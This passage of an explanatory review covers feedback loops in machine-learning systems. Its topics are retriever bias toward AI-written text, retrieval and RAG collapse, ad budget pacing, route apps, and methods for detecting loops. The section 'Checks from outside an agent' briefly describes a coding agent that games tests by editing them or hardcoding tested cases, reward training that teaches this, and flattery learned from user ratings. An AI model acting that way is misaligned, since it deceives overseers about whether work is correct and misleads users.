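The loop would be stronger if search engines ranked AI-written pages above equally relevant human ones. Many search systems use a *dense retriever*, which turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well they match the question. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers tended to rank machine-written passages above human passages with the same meaning, and called this *source bias*. Other researchers suggested that retrievers rank passages with predictable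 wording higher, and language models tend to produce such wording.

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the original result but traced it to how developers train retrievers. The original comparison used only retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl tested the retriever Contriever before and after this training, on scientific texts and machine-written versions of them. The table shows how often each kind of relevant text ranked first.

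| Contriever | Human text first | Machine-written text first |
|---|---|---|
| Before MS MARCO training | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| After MS MARCO training | 24.0% | 31.0% |

Other retrievers had no consistent preference before this training. Xion and Nejdl also measured how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself, and found that predictability matched relevance little better than chance. This is evidence against predictable wording as the main cause of the preference.

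In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Results for the other eight were mixed.

Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers learn to favour machine-written text from the relevance labels they are trained on. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific than other passages, and machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same ways, so a retriever that learns to favour these qualities will also favour machine-written text. Fluency alone can explain little of the effect, because the correlation between a passage's unpredictability and its retriever score was only about −0.03.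 But the difference between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent passages) of relevant and other passages was similar in direction to the difference between those of machine-written and human-written passages, and removing that component reduced the bias.

Keyword-based rankers, which count matching words, also vary in whether they rank AI-written or human-written text higher, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

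These experiments isolate style by comparing passages with the same meaning. A live search engine can also use other signals, such as how many sites link to a page. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5 per cent of pages on the least-linked websites are AI-written, compared with 11.6 per cent on the most-linked ones. A search engine that ranks well-linked pages higher could therefore offset a preference for AI style, which may be one reason Bing showed no such preference.

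The preference could still grow if a search company retrains its ranker on results that already contain a lot of AI-written text because of that preference. Xion and Nejdl found that training retrievers on machine-written passages strongly biased them towards such text. Neither study tested repeated rounds of retraining.

### Why accuracy is a poor alarm

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the South Korean search company NAVER tested what happens as AI-written pages accumulate. They collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. They then added one AI-written article per question in each of 20 rounds, until these articles made up 67 per cent of the pool.

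A small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote each article by combining some of the original pages. Its instructions were to act as a search engine optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the originals. One ranker, BM25, matched keywords, and the other was a language model. A language model then answered each question from the top ten pages.

| AI-written share of the pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, language model | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, language model |
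|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

The final figures were 80.95 per cent for BM25 and 79.98 per cent for the language model, so the abstract's "over 80%" is strictly true only of BM25. Random ranking would have shown 67 per cent. The articles' keywords probably partly explain why BM25 ranked them highly.

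Accuracy held steady because about 67 per cent of the AI-written articles contained the correct answer, compared with 52 per cent of the original pages. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed that the source of the answers had changed almost completely.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether sources are independent. Suppose ten people separately research the dose of a medicine, and each writes a page with a 90 per cent chance of being right. A chatbot that copies one page at random will be right 90 per cent of the time, and comparing the pages will usually expose a mistake. If all ten pages instead take the dose from one source with the same 90 per cent chance of being right, the chatbot is equally accurate, but the pages agree even when they are wrong. Questions such as which restaurant is best have no correct answer, so accuracy cannot reveal a loss of variety.

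Yu and colleagues describe their result as a collapse in the diversity of sources, but they measured only how many pages were AI-written, not how much the pages differed. Their experiment also lacks a full feedback loop. The articles all drew on the original web pages, never on an earlier answer, so errors could not build up from one round to the next.

In a separate test, the researchers added misleading pages. To make each one, a model wrote an attractive article without seeing the original results, then replaced facts with plausible errors. These pages filled 24 per cent of BM25's top ten when they made up half of the pool, and 19 per cent when they made up 67 per cent of it. The language-model ranker let through less than 0.1 per cent.

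The answering model rarely cited the misleading pages, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2 to 65.6 per cent. With the language-model ranker it fell by half a point, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. But the test may have been easy for the rankers, because the misleading pages lacked the material and keywords that had helped the other articles. A page that copied a good source and changed one crucial fact would be a harder test.

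### RAG collapse

Druck and Smith had models answer questions from web pages based on the models' own earlier answers. They started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the available pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the substance. Those articles became sources for later rounds.

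They compared three designs:

- *Replace All* swaps every source for a new article after each round.
- *Replace One* swaps one original source per round.
- *Search* adds one article per round to a pool, and a search step retrieves the ten most relevant excerpts.

A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. Any other question counted as collapsed when every pair of sampled answers were paraphrases of each other. The table shows the share of questions that collapsed with the version of GPT-5.2 that ran in ChatGPT.

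| Design | Comparisons, start | Comparisons, end | Other questions, start | Other questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. In a larger run of the Search design, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22 per cent at the start to 89 per cent at the end. Collapse did not occur when the researchers added no new articles.

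One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, the live video site. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds of Replace One, each name appeared in either every answer or none. In repeat runs of the simulation, different names survived. Chance removes rare names here much as it removes rare cases when a model trains on its own samples. Even among names that appeared in every answer at the start, 7 to 10 per cent had disappeared by the end.

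#### Why one article has so much influence

When a single article replaced one of the original sources, 22.8 per cent of comparison questions collapsed, compared with 28.7 per cent when articles replaced all the sources. The citation rate was 38.9 per cent for the model's own article, 9.4 per cent for original pages written by AI and 7.4 per cent for original pages written by humans.

The model might have cited its own articles more because they were better. To check this, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every source on eight qualities, then compared only sources with full marks for relevance, organisation and answering the question directly. The model's own articles still had a citation rate of 38.2 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for the originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, the citation rate was 26 percentage points higher for articles the model had written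 itself, while AI authorship alone added nothing.

This makes quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but it does not prove that models recognise and favour their own writing. The model had already reached the article's answer from nearly the same sources, so its next answer would naturally agree with the article. Repeating the test with an article that a different model wrote from the same sources would help separate the effect of authorship from that of agreement. Druck and Smith suggest a similar test for future work.

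#### How closely the simulation resembles real search

The Search design is the most realistic because new articles have to compete with the original pages. But every new article answers the exact question being tested, and nobody else publishes anything. For a question with ten original sources, the model's own articles would make up about three-quarters of the pool by round 30. On the live web, people would also publish new reviews, news and opinions, which could keep answers varied, as fresh human data does in training. The simulation does not test how much new human writing this would take.

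Commercial systems may also remove near-duplicate pages or seek out different viewpoints, but Druck and Smith do not know whether they do and did not test these remedies. An agency that studies how brands appear in AI answers has a commercial interest in the topic, but the researchers have published their raw data for others to check.

The simulation's starting data give some reason to doubt that collapse is already widespread. AI systems wrote about 40 per cent of the original sources for the comparison questions, yet only about 3 per cent of those questions had collapsed before the simulation began. Uniform answers became common only after the researchers added articles based on the model's own answers. Nobody has measured how many such articles appear in live search results.

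## Which loops hold behaviour steady, and when do they fail?

Many feedback loops stabilise behaviour by counteracting change. Engineers build some of these loops on purpose, as in software that spreads an advertising budget over a day. Others arise because people respond to a system's output, as when drivers leave a road that a navigation app has filled with traffic. Both kinds can fail when the correction is too strong or comes too late.

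### Pacing an advertising budget

An advertiser with an online budget of $96 a day usually wants the money to last all day. The platform auctions each advertising slot, and software bids for the advertiser. Each bid is usually a price per click multiplied by a model's estimate of the chance of a click. The money runs out early if the bids are too high, and some of it goes unspent if they are too low.

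Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, describes a controller that prevents both. It divides the day into intervals of, say, 15 minutes and gives each a share of the budget in proportion to the number of auctions it expects. It then regularly compares actual spending with the target and adjusts the bid:

error = 1 − actual spending / target spending

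new bid = old bid × exp(K × error)

Overspending makes the error negative, so the bid falls. K sets the strength of the correction. This correction is the proportional part of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. The integral part responds to the accumulated error, and the derivative part responds to how fast the error is changing. *Bid Optimization by Multivariable Control in Display Advertising* (2019) calls PID the most widely adopted feedback controller in industry.

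The loop steadies spending only if the error has the correct sign. One formula in Chen's guide subtracts the target from the spending, which would raise the bid after overspending and create a runaway loop. The guide's full algorithm uses the correct sign.

Suppose traffic is even, so the target is $1 per interval, and a bid of $0.50 would meet it exactly. Spending rises with the square of the bid. The controller starts with a bid of $0.60 and updates it once per interval.

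| K | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Interval 4 | Interval 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1.44 | $1.16 | $1.07 | $1.03 | $1.02 |
| 0.75 | $1.44 | $0.74 | $1.09 | $0.95 | $1.02 |
| 1.1 | $1.44 | $0.55 | $1.48 | $0.51 | $1.50 |

At K = 0.25, each update removes about half the error. At 0.75, the controller overshoots but still settles. At 1.1, it ends up alternating between about $0.50 and $1.50. These average $1, so the day's total would look almost right.

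Near the target, each update removes a share of the error equal to K times the sensitivity of spending to the bid. The loop settles only if that product is below 2. The sensitivity here is 2. If spending rose with the fourth power of the bid instead, the sensitivity would be 4, so K = 0.75 would give a product of 3 and the loop would not settle. A value of K that works for one campaign can therefore fail for another.

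None of these runs corrects for earlier overspending. *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020) does so by resetting the target every hour to the remaining budget divided by the remaining hours.

In *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025) tested several controllers in live auctions at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They chose small budgets with large audiences, where a slight change in the bid can have a large effect on spending. Their controller multiplies every bid by a pacing factor, which it raises or lowers in fixed steps, with larger steps for larger errors. The table compares each version with the controller Snap was already using.

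| Version | Pacing error | Volatility of the pacing factor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard steps | +88% | +133% |
| Standard steps, with spending averaged over 20 updates | +173% | +210% |
| Standard steps, with the pacing factor averaged over 10 updates | +70% | −3% |
| Smaller steps | −13% | −54% |

The controller's standard steps were too large and caused persistent swings. Averaging the spending data to remove noise made the swings worse because the controller was then reacting to old information. An average of the latest 20 readings reflects spending about ten updates ago.

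Smaller steps gave the best results, but only once spending had reached a steady level. The campaigns took nearly half a day to reach it and badly underspent until then, and the 13 per cent improvement excludes that period. Apparaju and colleagues write that the version with the averaged pacing factor closely followed the ideal spending, which is hard to reconcile with a 70 per cent larger error.

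Paying per click also introduces a delay, because the advertiser is charged only after someone clicks. Spending can look too low in the meantime, so the controller may keep raising the bid until the late clicks arrive and the campaign overspends. Chen suggests making smaller corrections, updating less often, or counting the expected cost of ads that users have already seen.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

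A stabilising loop can also form when people act on a prediction to stop it from coming true. Suppose a hospital has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients, and 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would normally be readmitted. A model learns these rates, and nurses call every patient whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent. The calls reduce readmissions among the high-risk patients from 40 to 10.

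The model has helped to prevent 30 readmissions, but it now looks useless because 90 of the 100 patients it flagged did not come back, and its scores no longer separate patients who return from those who don't. It would have looked much more accurate if the nurses had ignored every warning.

Retraining can then undo the success. A new model fitted to that year's records predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone, so the nurses stop calling and 40 high-risk patients are readmitted the next year. The next model learns to flag high-risk patients again. Readmissions rise and fall, although each model is accurate for the records it was trained on.

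To avoid this, the hospital needs to predict what would happen without a call. That requires a record of who received one and data on similar patients who did not. Those data can come from before the model was deployed, if they are recent enough, or from a holdout, a randomly chosen group of patients whom the nurses do not call on the model's advice. If the calls work, some patients in the holdout will miss a call that would have helped them.

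Fraudsters also adapt to detection. Suppose a bank blocks transfers of more than $1,000 to new accounts. Some fraudsters give up, while others send $900 at a time. The bank then catches less fraud, but it can't tell from this alone whether there is less fraud or it is missing more.

The bank may also never learn whether a blocked transfer was fraudulent. If it leaves blocked transfers out of the training data, most of the remaining large transfers will be honest ones the model allowed. The next model may then score large transfers as safe and let the old fraud through again.

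### Two roads and one app

Navigation apps should balance traffic, because a crowded road slows down and the app then recommends another. Whether this works depends on how many drivers follow the recommendation and how old the app's traffic data is.

Suppose 1,000 cars are travelling on two parallel roads with frequent links between them. Each road takes 10 minutes, plus a minute for every 100 cars on it. With 600 cars on road A and 400 on road B, the times are 16 and 14 minutes. In each round, for every minute of difference the app reports, 25 cars switch from the slower road to the faster one.

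When the reports are current, 50 cars leave road A in the first round and 25 in the second, so the imbalance halves each round. The last column below shows what happens if the reports are three rounds old and the imbalance had already lasted that long.

| Round | Cars on A, current reports | Cars on A, reports three rounds old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 550 | 550 |
| 2 | 525 | 500 |
| 3 | 512 | 450 |
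| 6 | 502 | 375 |
| 12 | 500 | 650 |
| 19 | 500 | 322 |

With old reports, the app still shows road A as two minutes slower in round 2, even though the roads are now balanced, so drivers keep leaving road A. By the time the reports catch up, road B is crowded, and each swing is larger than the one before.

Reacting too strongly has a similar effect, even without a delay. If 110 cars switched for every minute of difference, the first round would move 220 cars off road A, leaving 380 there, and the next round would bring the number up to 644.

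Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, found the same pattern in a more detailed two-road model. Traffic settled when the delay was below a critical value, but with longer delays the swings grew until both roads were jammed. Simulations of individual cars on a small grid of streets gave similar results.

Averaging the reported travel times over a longer period could prevent these jams when the information was very late. When the information was nearly current, averaging made congestion more likely by adding delay, much as it did for Snap's controller. Giving late information to only some drivers also helped, because the others chose at random and so didn't add to the overreaction.

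The delays in this model are long, though. Krall and colleagues measure delay in multiples of the time it takes to drive an empty road, and in the two-road model, averaging reliably helped when the delay was about ten times that long. For a road that takes ten minutes to drive when empty, the information would be about 100 minutes old.

*Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) proves that traffic can swing back and forth between roads even when drivers have current information. In the paper's model, drivers shift gradually towards the faster road. When two congested roads reach the same density, most drivers are still choosing the one that used to be faster, so it fills up further. The swings continue indefinitely under these conditions, but they die out when traffic flows freely. Adjusting how quickly drivers react can also restore stability.

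The paper finds this model consistent with sensor data from two Californian freeways. But the data cover only one day and can't show that apps caused the pattern. People produce such fluctuations without an app. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007), groups of 18 people repeatedly chose between two routes. The average number on each route came close to equilibrium, but the fluctuations lasted until the end of the sessions.

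Navigation apps can also concentrate traffic without causing swings. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. Drivers used 4 to 14 per cent fewer road segments when all of them followed a service than when none did. In heavy traffic, emissions usually fell as the first drivers adopted a service, but the benefit often shrank at high adoption. With Bing Maps in Rome, emissions eventually rose to 9 per cent above the level with no adoption.

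The simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues left out the stabilising loop. They requested routes based on typical traffic, so the services could not respond to the congestion that their own recommendations caused. A live app might spread drivers out more or make them swing between routes.

Google Research changed Google Maps' recommendations in ten large American cities. The modified app guided some trips away from selected congested road segments and towards alternatives with similar travel times. The researchers reported in *Nature Cities* in 2026 that driving speeds rose measurably and emissions fell. The ordinary recommendations had therefore left room for improvement, even though they gave each driver a fast route. The experiment did not test for swings in traffic.

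### Checks from outside an agent

A failed test or a compiler error can stabilise a coding agent's behaviour, because it gives the agent a reason to change the faulty code. It also provides information that the agent doesn't have when it only rereads its own work. In earlier experiments, such rereading was an unreliable check.

The quality of that information matters a lot. Serval's reminders corrected the count because the software always had the right value. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent improved when it stored only plans that matched the correct answer, but it did worse when it stored plans that a language model had approved than when it stored nothing new.

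An accurate check can also be too weak. For example, error messages did not overcome the tendency of Gumaan's small models to copy faulty code.

Repeated attempts create another problem, because tests rarely cover everything. Suppose an agent's attempts at two tasks turn out as follows.

| Task | Right, passes the tests | Wrong, passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 2% | 38% |
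| Hard | 1% | 2% | 97% |

On the easy task, 40 per cent of first attempts are wrong. If the agent retries until it passes, only 3 per cent of its final solutions are wrong. On the hard task, the same procedure produces a wrong solution two times out of three. Stopping after five failed attempts would reduce that to about 9 per cent, and in most cases the agent would report that it had failed.

Training on these results can make the problem worse. If a developer rewards every solution that passes, two-thirds of the rewarded solutions to the hard task are wrong, and the model learns ways to get past the tests. An agent with enough access might also edit the tests, or write code that works only for the tested cases. A check reduces error when the easiest way to pass it is to do the task properly. Hiding the tests from the agent and preventing it from changing them helps, because this removes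 some of the easier ways to pass.

Human correction has similar limits, although a person can reject code that passes every test but does the wrong thing. People may approve work for the wrong reasons, as with the thumbs-up ratings that probably made GPT-4o more flattering. Their feedback also corrects nothing if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI released that model despite its expert testers' doubts. And people can be too slow to stop a runaway agent like the one Mandiant described.

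### Loops that hold a bad state steady

A feedback loop can settle on a wrong estimate. Suppose a video service shows each new video to five people and drops it if none of them watch it. A video that 30 per cent of users would watch still has a 17 per cent chance of being dropped. The service then collects no more data on that video, so its estimate of the share of users who would watch it stays at zero.

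The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the first five people all watch a video that few others want, the service shows it widely, and the low viewing figures soon correct the estimate. The loop therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates. The sleep-reminder experiment may have worked by breaking such a loop, since it showed people videos that the system would otherwise have withheld. In the earlier example, giving every dropped video a second trial with five new people would cut the chance of losing the video from 17 to 3 per cent.

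People can also stop applying to a system that rejects them. Pagan and colleagues discuss a college that admits fewer applicants from one group, which discourages others in the group from applying the next year. Eventually the group may disappear from the applicant pool. The college's records would then contain no rejected applicants from that group, and its admission rates could look fair.

Traffic can also settle into a bad state. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) proves that traffic in its two-route model always converges to a stable equilibrium. But in some cases, part of the traffic never gets onto either road, even though the two roads together have room for all of it.

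Suppose 2,400 cars arrive each hour, and a short road can carry 1,000 cars an hour and a long road 2,000. Driving the short road takes 15 minutes even when it is full, and the long road takes 25, so an app keeps recommending the short road. If half of the drivers follow the app and the rest take the long road, 1,200 cars an hour try to enter the short road. The queue at its entrance grows by 200 cars an hour, while the long road could carry 800 more.

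This happens because drivers in the model compare travel times on the two roads but leave out the wait to enter them. Sensors on the roads would show steady traffic and no jam, and only a count at the entrance would reveal the queue.

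## How can an operator find out whether a loop exists?

Operators usually track a live model's predictions, accuracy and input data. A feedback loop can change all three, but events outside the system can change them in the same way. To tell these causes apart, an operator can vary some of the system's outputs at random and check whether later inputs vary with them. Without such an experiment, the operator has to rely on strong assumptions about past records.

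### Why ordinary monitoring is not enough

Successive predictions can correlate strongly without any loop, as with the election page. Suppose pages differ in their real newsiness with a standard deviation of 1, and each day's score adds a fresh error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between Monday's and Tuesday's scores is then 0.92, even though the gain is zero. A steady AUC doesn't rule out a loop either, because a hospital model's AUC can stay flat while a loop multiplies its false alarms.

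Many teams also run drift detectors, which raise an alarm when recent data differ from earlier data. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that an alarm shows, at best, that the two chosen batches of data look different. Checking whether the process that produced them changed is often infeasible.

Even a real change in the data can have several causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service whose records show users becoming less active. People may be listening less for reasons unrelated to the model (intrinsic drift), or a fault in joining two data tables may have filled in zeros for active users. The service's own recommendations could also have driven listeners away, which would be performative drift, a change caused by the model's own predictions. The activity figures would look the same in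 all three cases, so a detector that only compares batches cannot distinguish intrinsic from performative drift.

Detectors that monitor only a model's inputs can miss some changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) shows that accuracy can fall while the input distribution stays the same. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of readmission warnings, which can change patients' outcomes without changing their features.

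In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested two popular drift detectors on simulated data with a known loop. ADWIN, which monitors the features, reliably detected all but the weakest loops when the model was a simple threshold rule. DDM, which looks for rising errors, detected nothing because the loop made the model's predictions more accurate. Neither can distinguish a loop from an outside change. Once a loop has settled, the data stop changing, so there is no drift to detect.

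### Adding noise to the predictions

If an operator knows how a model's output might feed back into the model, it can test for a loop by switching off that route in a small experiment. In a large company, though, many models feed into each other, and perhaps nobody knows all the routes. Wager and colleagues propose a four-step noise test that does not require a list of them.

1. Compute each case's prediction as usual, draw a small random number for it, and record both.
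2. Publish the sum of the two, so that rankings and everything else downstream use the noisy version.
3. In the next round, compute each case's new prediction from its latest data.
4. Regress the new predictions on the old noise. The slope is an estimate of the loop gain.

The noise comes from a random number generator, so it is unrelated to elections, famous names or anything else that affects a page's clicks. If pages that received +0.1 score higher the next day than pages that received −0.1, publishing the noisy scores must have caused the difference. With a gain of 0.5, the average difference would be 0.1.

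In the linear case, the estimate and its standard error are

estimated gain = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

standard error ≈ s / (σ × √n)

where n is the number of cases, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the spread (also a standard deviation) of the next predictions. Much of that spread has nothing to do with the loop, and today's prediction can account for a large part of it. Wager and colleagues therefore subtract the value that today's prediction would lead them to expect. Only the remaining spread then counts towards s.

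Suppose the remaining spread is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 50,000 cases. The standard error is 1/(0.1 × √50,000), or about 0.045. A gain of 0.2 is more than four standard errors from zero, so it would show clearly. A gain of 0.05 is about one standard error from zero and could easily be chance. To detect it as clearly as the gain of 0.2, the operator would need 16 times as many cases (800,000) or noise with four times the standard deviation (0.4).

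Skipping the subtraction can make the test too imprecise to be useful. If the full spread were 3, the standard error would be 0.13, and even a gain of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. A result of zero with a standard error of 0.045 rules out gains above about 0.09, but not smaller ones.

The noise often makes predictions only slightly worse. In the log-odds units that Wager and colleagues use, a typical push of 0.1 moves a prediction from 50 to 52.5 per cent. If the harm depends mainly on the largest push, they suggest adding or subtracting a fixed amount at random instead of drawing from a bell curve, which occasionally produces a large value.

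#### When the response is not a straight line

The gain may depend on the score. For example, a search engine might feature only pages that score above 0, so a small change in a score matters only near 0. Wager and colleagues therefore also give a version of the test that estimates a feedback curve, f, where f(y) is the amount that publishing a score of y adds to the next score.

The operator first fits a smooth curve that predicts each page's next score from its current score before noise, then subtracts that prediction from the actual next score. The remainder should depend on whether the noise moved the page to a higher or lower part of f than the average draw would have. The operator then searches for the f that best explains these remainders, building it from smooth pieces and allowing a jump at any threshold in the system.

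Suppose featuring a page adds 0.4 to its next score. If the page scores −0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it crosses the threshold of 0 about 31 per cent of the time. Comparing the next scores of similar pages that did and did not cross reveals the 0.4 increase. A page that scores −1 almost never crosses, so it can't be used in this comparison.

This method recovers the shape of the feedback curve but not its height. If publishing a score added 0.4 to the next one whatever the published value, the noise would not affect the next score, and the method would miss the effect. Wager and colleagues therefore set the average feedback to zero by convention.

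#### What the pilot tested

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that a search engine was using, but they simulated the feedback. They took about 100,000 records from the engine's logs, fitted the classifier on half of them and used half a dozen rules to add feedback to the other half. One rule raised a feature by a random amount if it was already high and the published score was above 0. They then ran five simulated periods with noise of 0.1.

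The estimated curve was close to the true one, but the researchers had told the method where to look for a jump. The result is still good evidence that the test can find feedback in realistic data, because the rules broke the assumption that feedback simply adds to the score. It doesn't show that the search engine had a loop. The company was about to connect the classifier more closely to other models, and the team wanted an early warning if that created a loop.

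#### Loops that independent noise misses

The test adds separate noise to each case and measures the effect on that same case. If an effect spreads to other cases, the slope can be misleading. Suppose a list of results has ten places. Raising one page's score gets it a place and more clicks, so the measured gain is positive. But raising every score equally leaves the ranking and the clicks unchanged, so the gain for a shift shared by all pages is zero.

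Retraining can cause the opposite error, in which the test misses a real loop. If the developer refits the classifier on everybody's clicks, the noise on one page slightly changes the scores of all pages. The regression cannot link that change to the page's own noise, so it can estimate a gain near zero even when there is a strong loop through the training data. The theory behind the test assumes that the classifier's weights stay fixed. To find a training loop, the operator would have to shift whole groups of cases in the same direction and train a separate model on each group.

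### The checkerboard test

The noise test follows the same cases from one round to the next, so it cannot detect a loop that changes which cases appear. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test for that kind of loop. In their test, the operator temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern.

1. Divide the range of one feature into regions.
2. For a set number of cases, the trial length, predict class 1 for every case in half of the regions and class 0 for every case in the others.
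3. Swap the predictions and run another trial. Keep alternating.
4. In each trial, compare the first cases with the last. Measure how the density of cases changed where the forced prediction was right, and how it changed where the prediction was wrong.
5. Test whether these two sets of changes differ by more than chance would explain.

For example, a bank might approve every applicant from a lower income band and refuse every applicant from a higher one for 1,000 applications, then do the reverse for the next 1,000. If approvals attract similar applicants, applications from the lower band will increase in the first period and applications from the higher band will increase in the second. A recession might also bring in more applicants on low incomes, but that trend would not reverse each time the bank swapped its rule.

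In the standard simulation, each run had 100,000 cases and a trial length of 1,000. The test falsely reported a loop in 0 to 20 per cent of runs without one, depending on the settings, although the researchers had set the significance level at 1 per cent. They describe these rates as low, but the upper end seems high. If one system in ten has a loop and the test finds every one, only 36 per cent of alarms are real at a false detection rate of 20 per cent, compared with 92 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The false alarms often came from only one of the two classes, so requiring a detection in both should reduce them.

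Longer trials made detection more likely because the loop had more time to develop. Detection became much less likely when sudden outside changes came more often than once per trial. A group of cases that gradually moved from one region to another during a trial could be mistaken for a loop.

The main drawback is the number of wrong predictions. If a region's mix of cases is steady, alternating between the two classes is right half the time on average, whatever the mix. A full test of 100,000 cases would therefore produce about 50,000 wrong predictions, which no lender or hospital could accept. The operator can apply the pattern to only some cases and leave the rest to the model, but this weakens the test. When that model guessed at random, it could handle up to 75 per cent of cases before detection dropped much, but when it was a threshold rule that caused drift of its own, detection had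 already dropped at 25 per cent.

Gower-Winter and colleagues could not find any real dataset with a known loop, so they added loops to three public datasets. The test worked almost perfectly on the drinking water and loan data, except for the weakest loops. It found nothing in the credit card data, because only 0.172 per cent of the transactions were fraudulent. This is a serious limitation, since fraud detection is an obvious place to use such a test. The researchers have not yet tried it on a live system.

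### Comparing people who do and do not get the system

Operators can also compare the live system's results with results from conditions where it has little or no influence. The methods for doing this rely on different assumptions, but all of them have problems with interference, where one person's treatment affects another person's results.

| Method | What the operator must assume | Main cost | How interference spoils it |
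|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | the system does not influence the held-out group | the group goes without the system | other users pass the influence on, so the effect looks too small |
| Switching off by period or region | effects fade before the next switch, and regions are separate | worse service while off, and few independent comparisons | influence crosses periods and borders |
| Random exploration | the random choices cover the cases of interest | some poor recommendations | the new data also change what other users see |
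| Logs alone | past predictions varied in a usable way | weak conclusions | effects on other people look like effects of their own features |

#### Holdouts

When Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of its users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this holdout group to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' tweets. In Canada, the increase was 43 per cent for the Liberals and 167 per cent for the Conservatives.

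These figures probably understate the effect, because people in the holdout saw tweets shared by users with ranked timelines. If ranking raised a tweet's reach by 60 per cent among those users and, through sharing, by 20 per cent in the holdout, the comparison would show a rise of only 33 per cent (1.6/1.2). Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment's results changed the system being tested.

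One advantage of a permanent holdout over switching a system off is that its members have no habits left over from using it. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed a conservative account from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent, but switching it off for people already using it left their share at about 10 per cent, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

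A difference in reach shows that the system affects people, but not that the effect feeds back into the system. To check for a loop, the operator can run the same model on both groups' data. If the average prediction differs between the holdout and the other group, the model's earlier outputs must have changed its inputs. This is a group-level version of the comparison Wager and colleagues use to define feedback.

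Operators can hold out items as well as users. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running test at Pinterest in which one group of users sees only content from before the test began. The other group also sees new content, but Pinterest removes the same amount of content at random from that group's pool. Otherwise, the second group might do better just because it had more to choose from.

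#### When both groups share training data

Many experiments compare two versions of a recommender that learn from the same logs, so each version benefits from data the other collected. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

Brennan and colleagues examined a live test in which a large recommender boosted recently published content in a random 25 per cent of countries. Among the other countries, viewing of recent content rose more in those whose users tended to watch the same things as users in the boosted countries. This suggests that the shared model learned which new items were good from one set of countries and then recommended them in the other. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not rigorous proof, because it relies on a correlation between countries.

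Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses a greedy algorithm that always picks the option with the best record so far. Alone, it can get stuck on a poor option because it never tries the others. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it learns about the other options without the losses from testing them, so it scores better in the experiment. Li, Wang and Wang suggest checking what happens as the apparent winner gets more traffic. If overall results get worse, the experiment has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

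Small tests can also miss benefits that depend on a loop. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a redesign of thumbnails on the games platform Roblox. The redesign made no clear difference in tests, but results improved after each stage of the launch. Creators may have adapted their images to the new format only once many people could see it. The evidence is limited because the paper gives no figures and a before-and-after comparison can reflect the effects of other changes.

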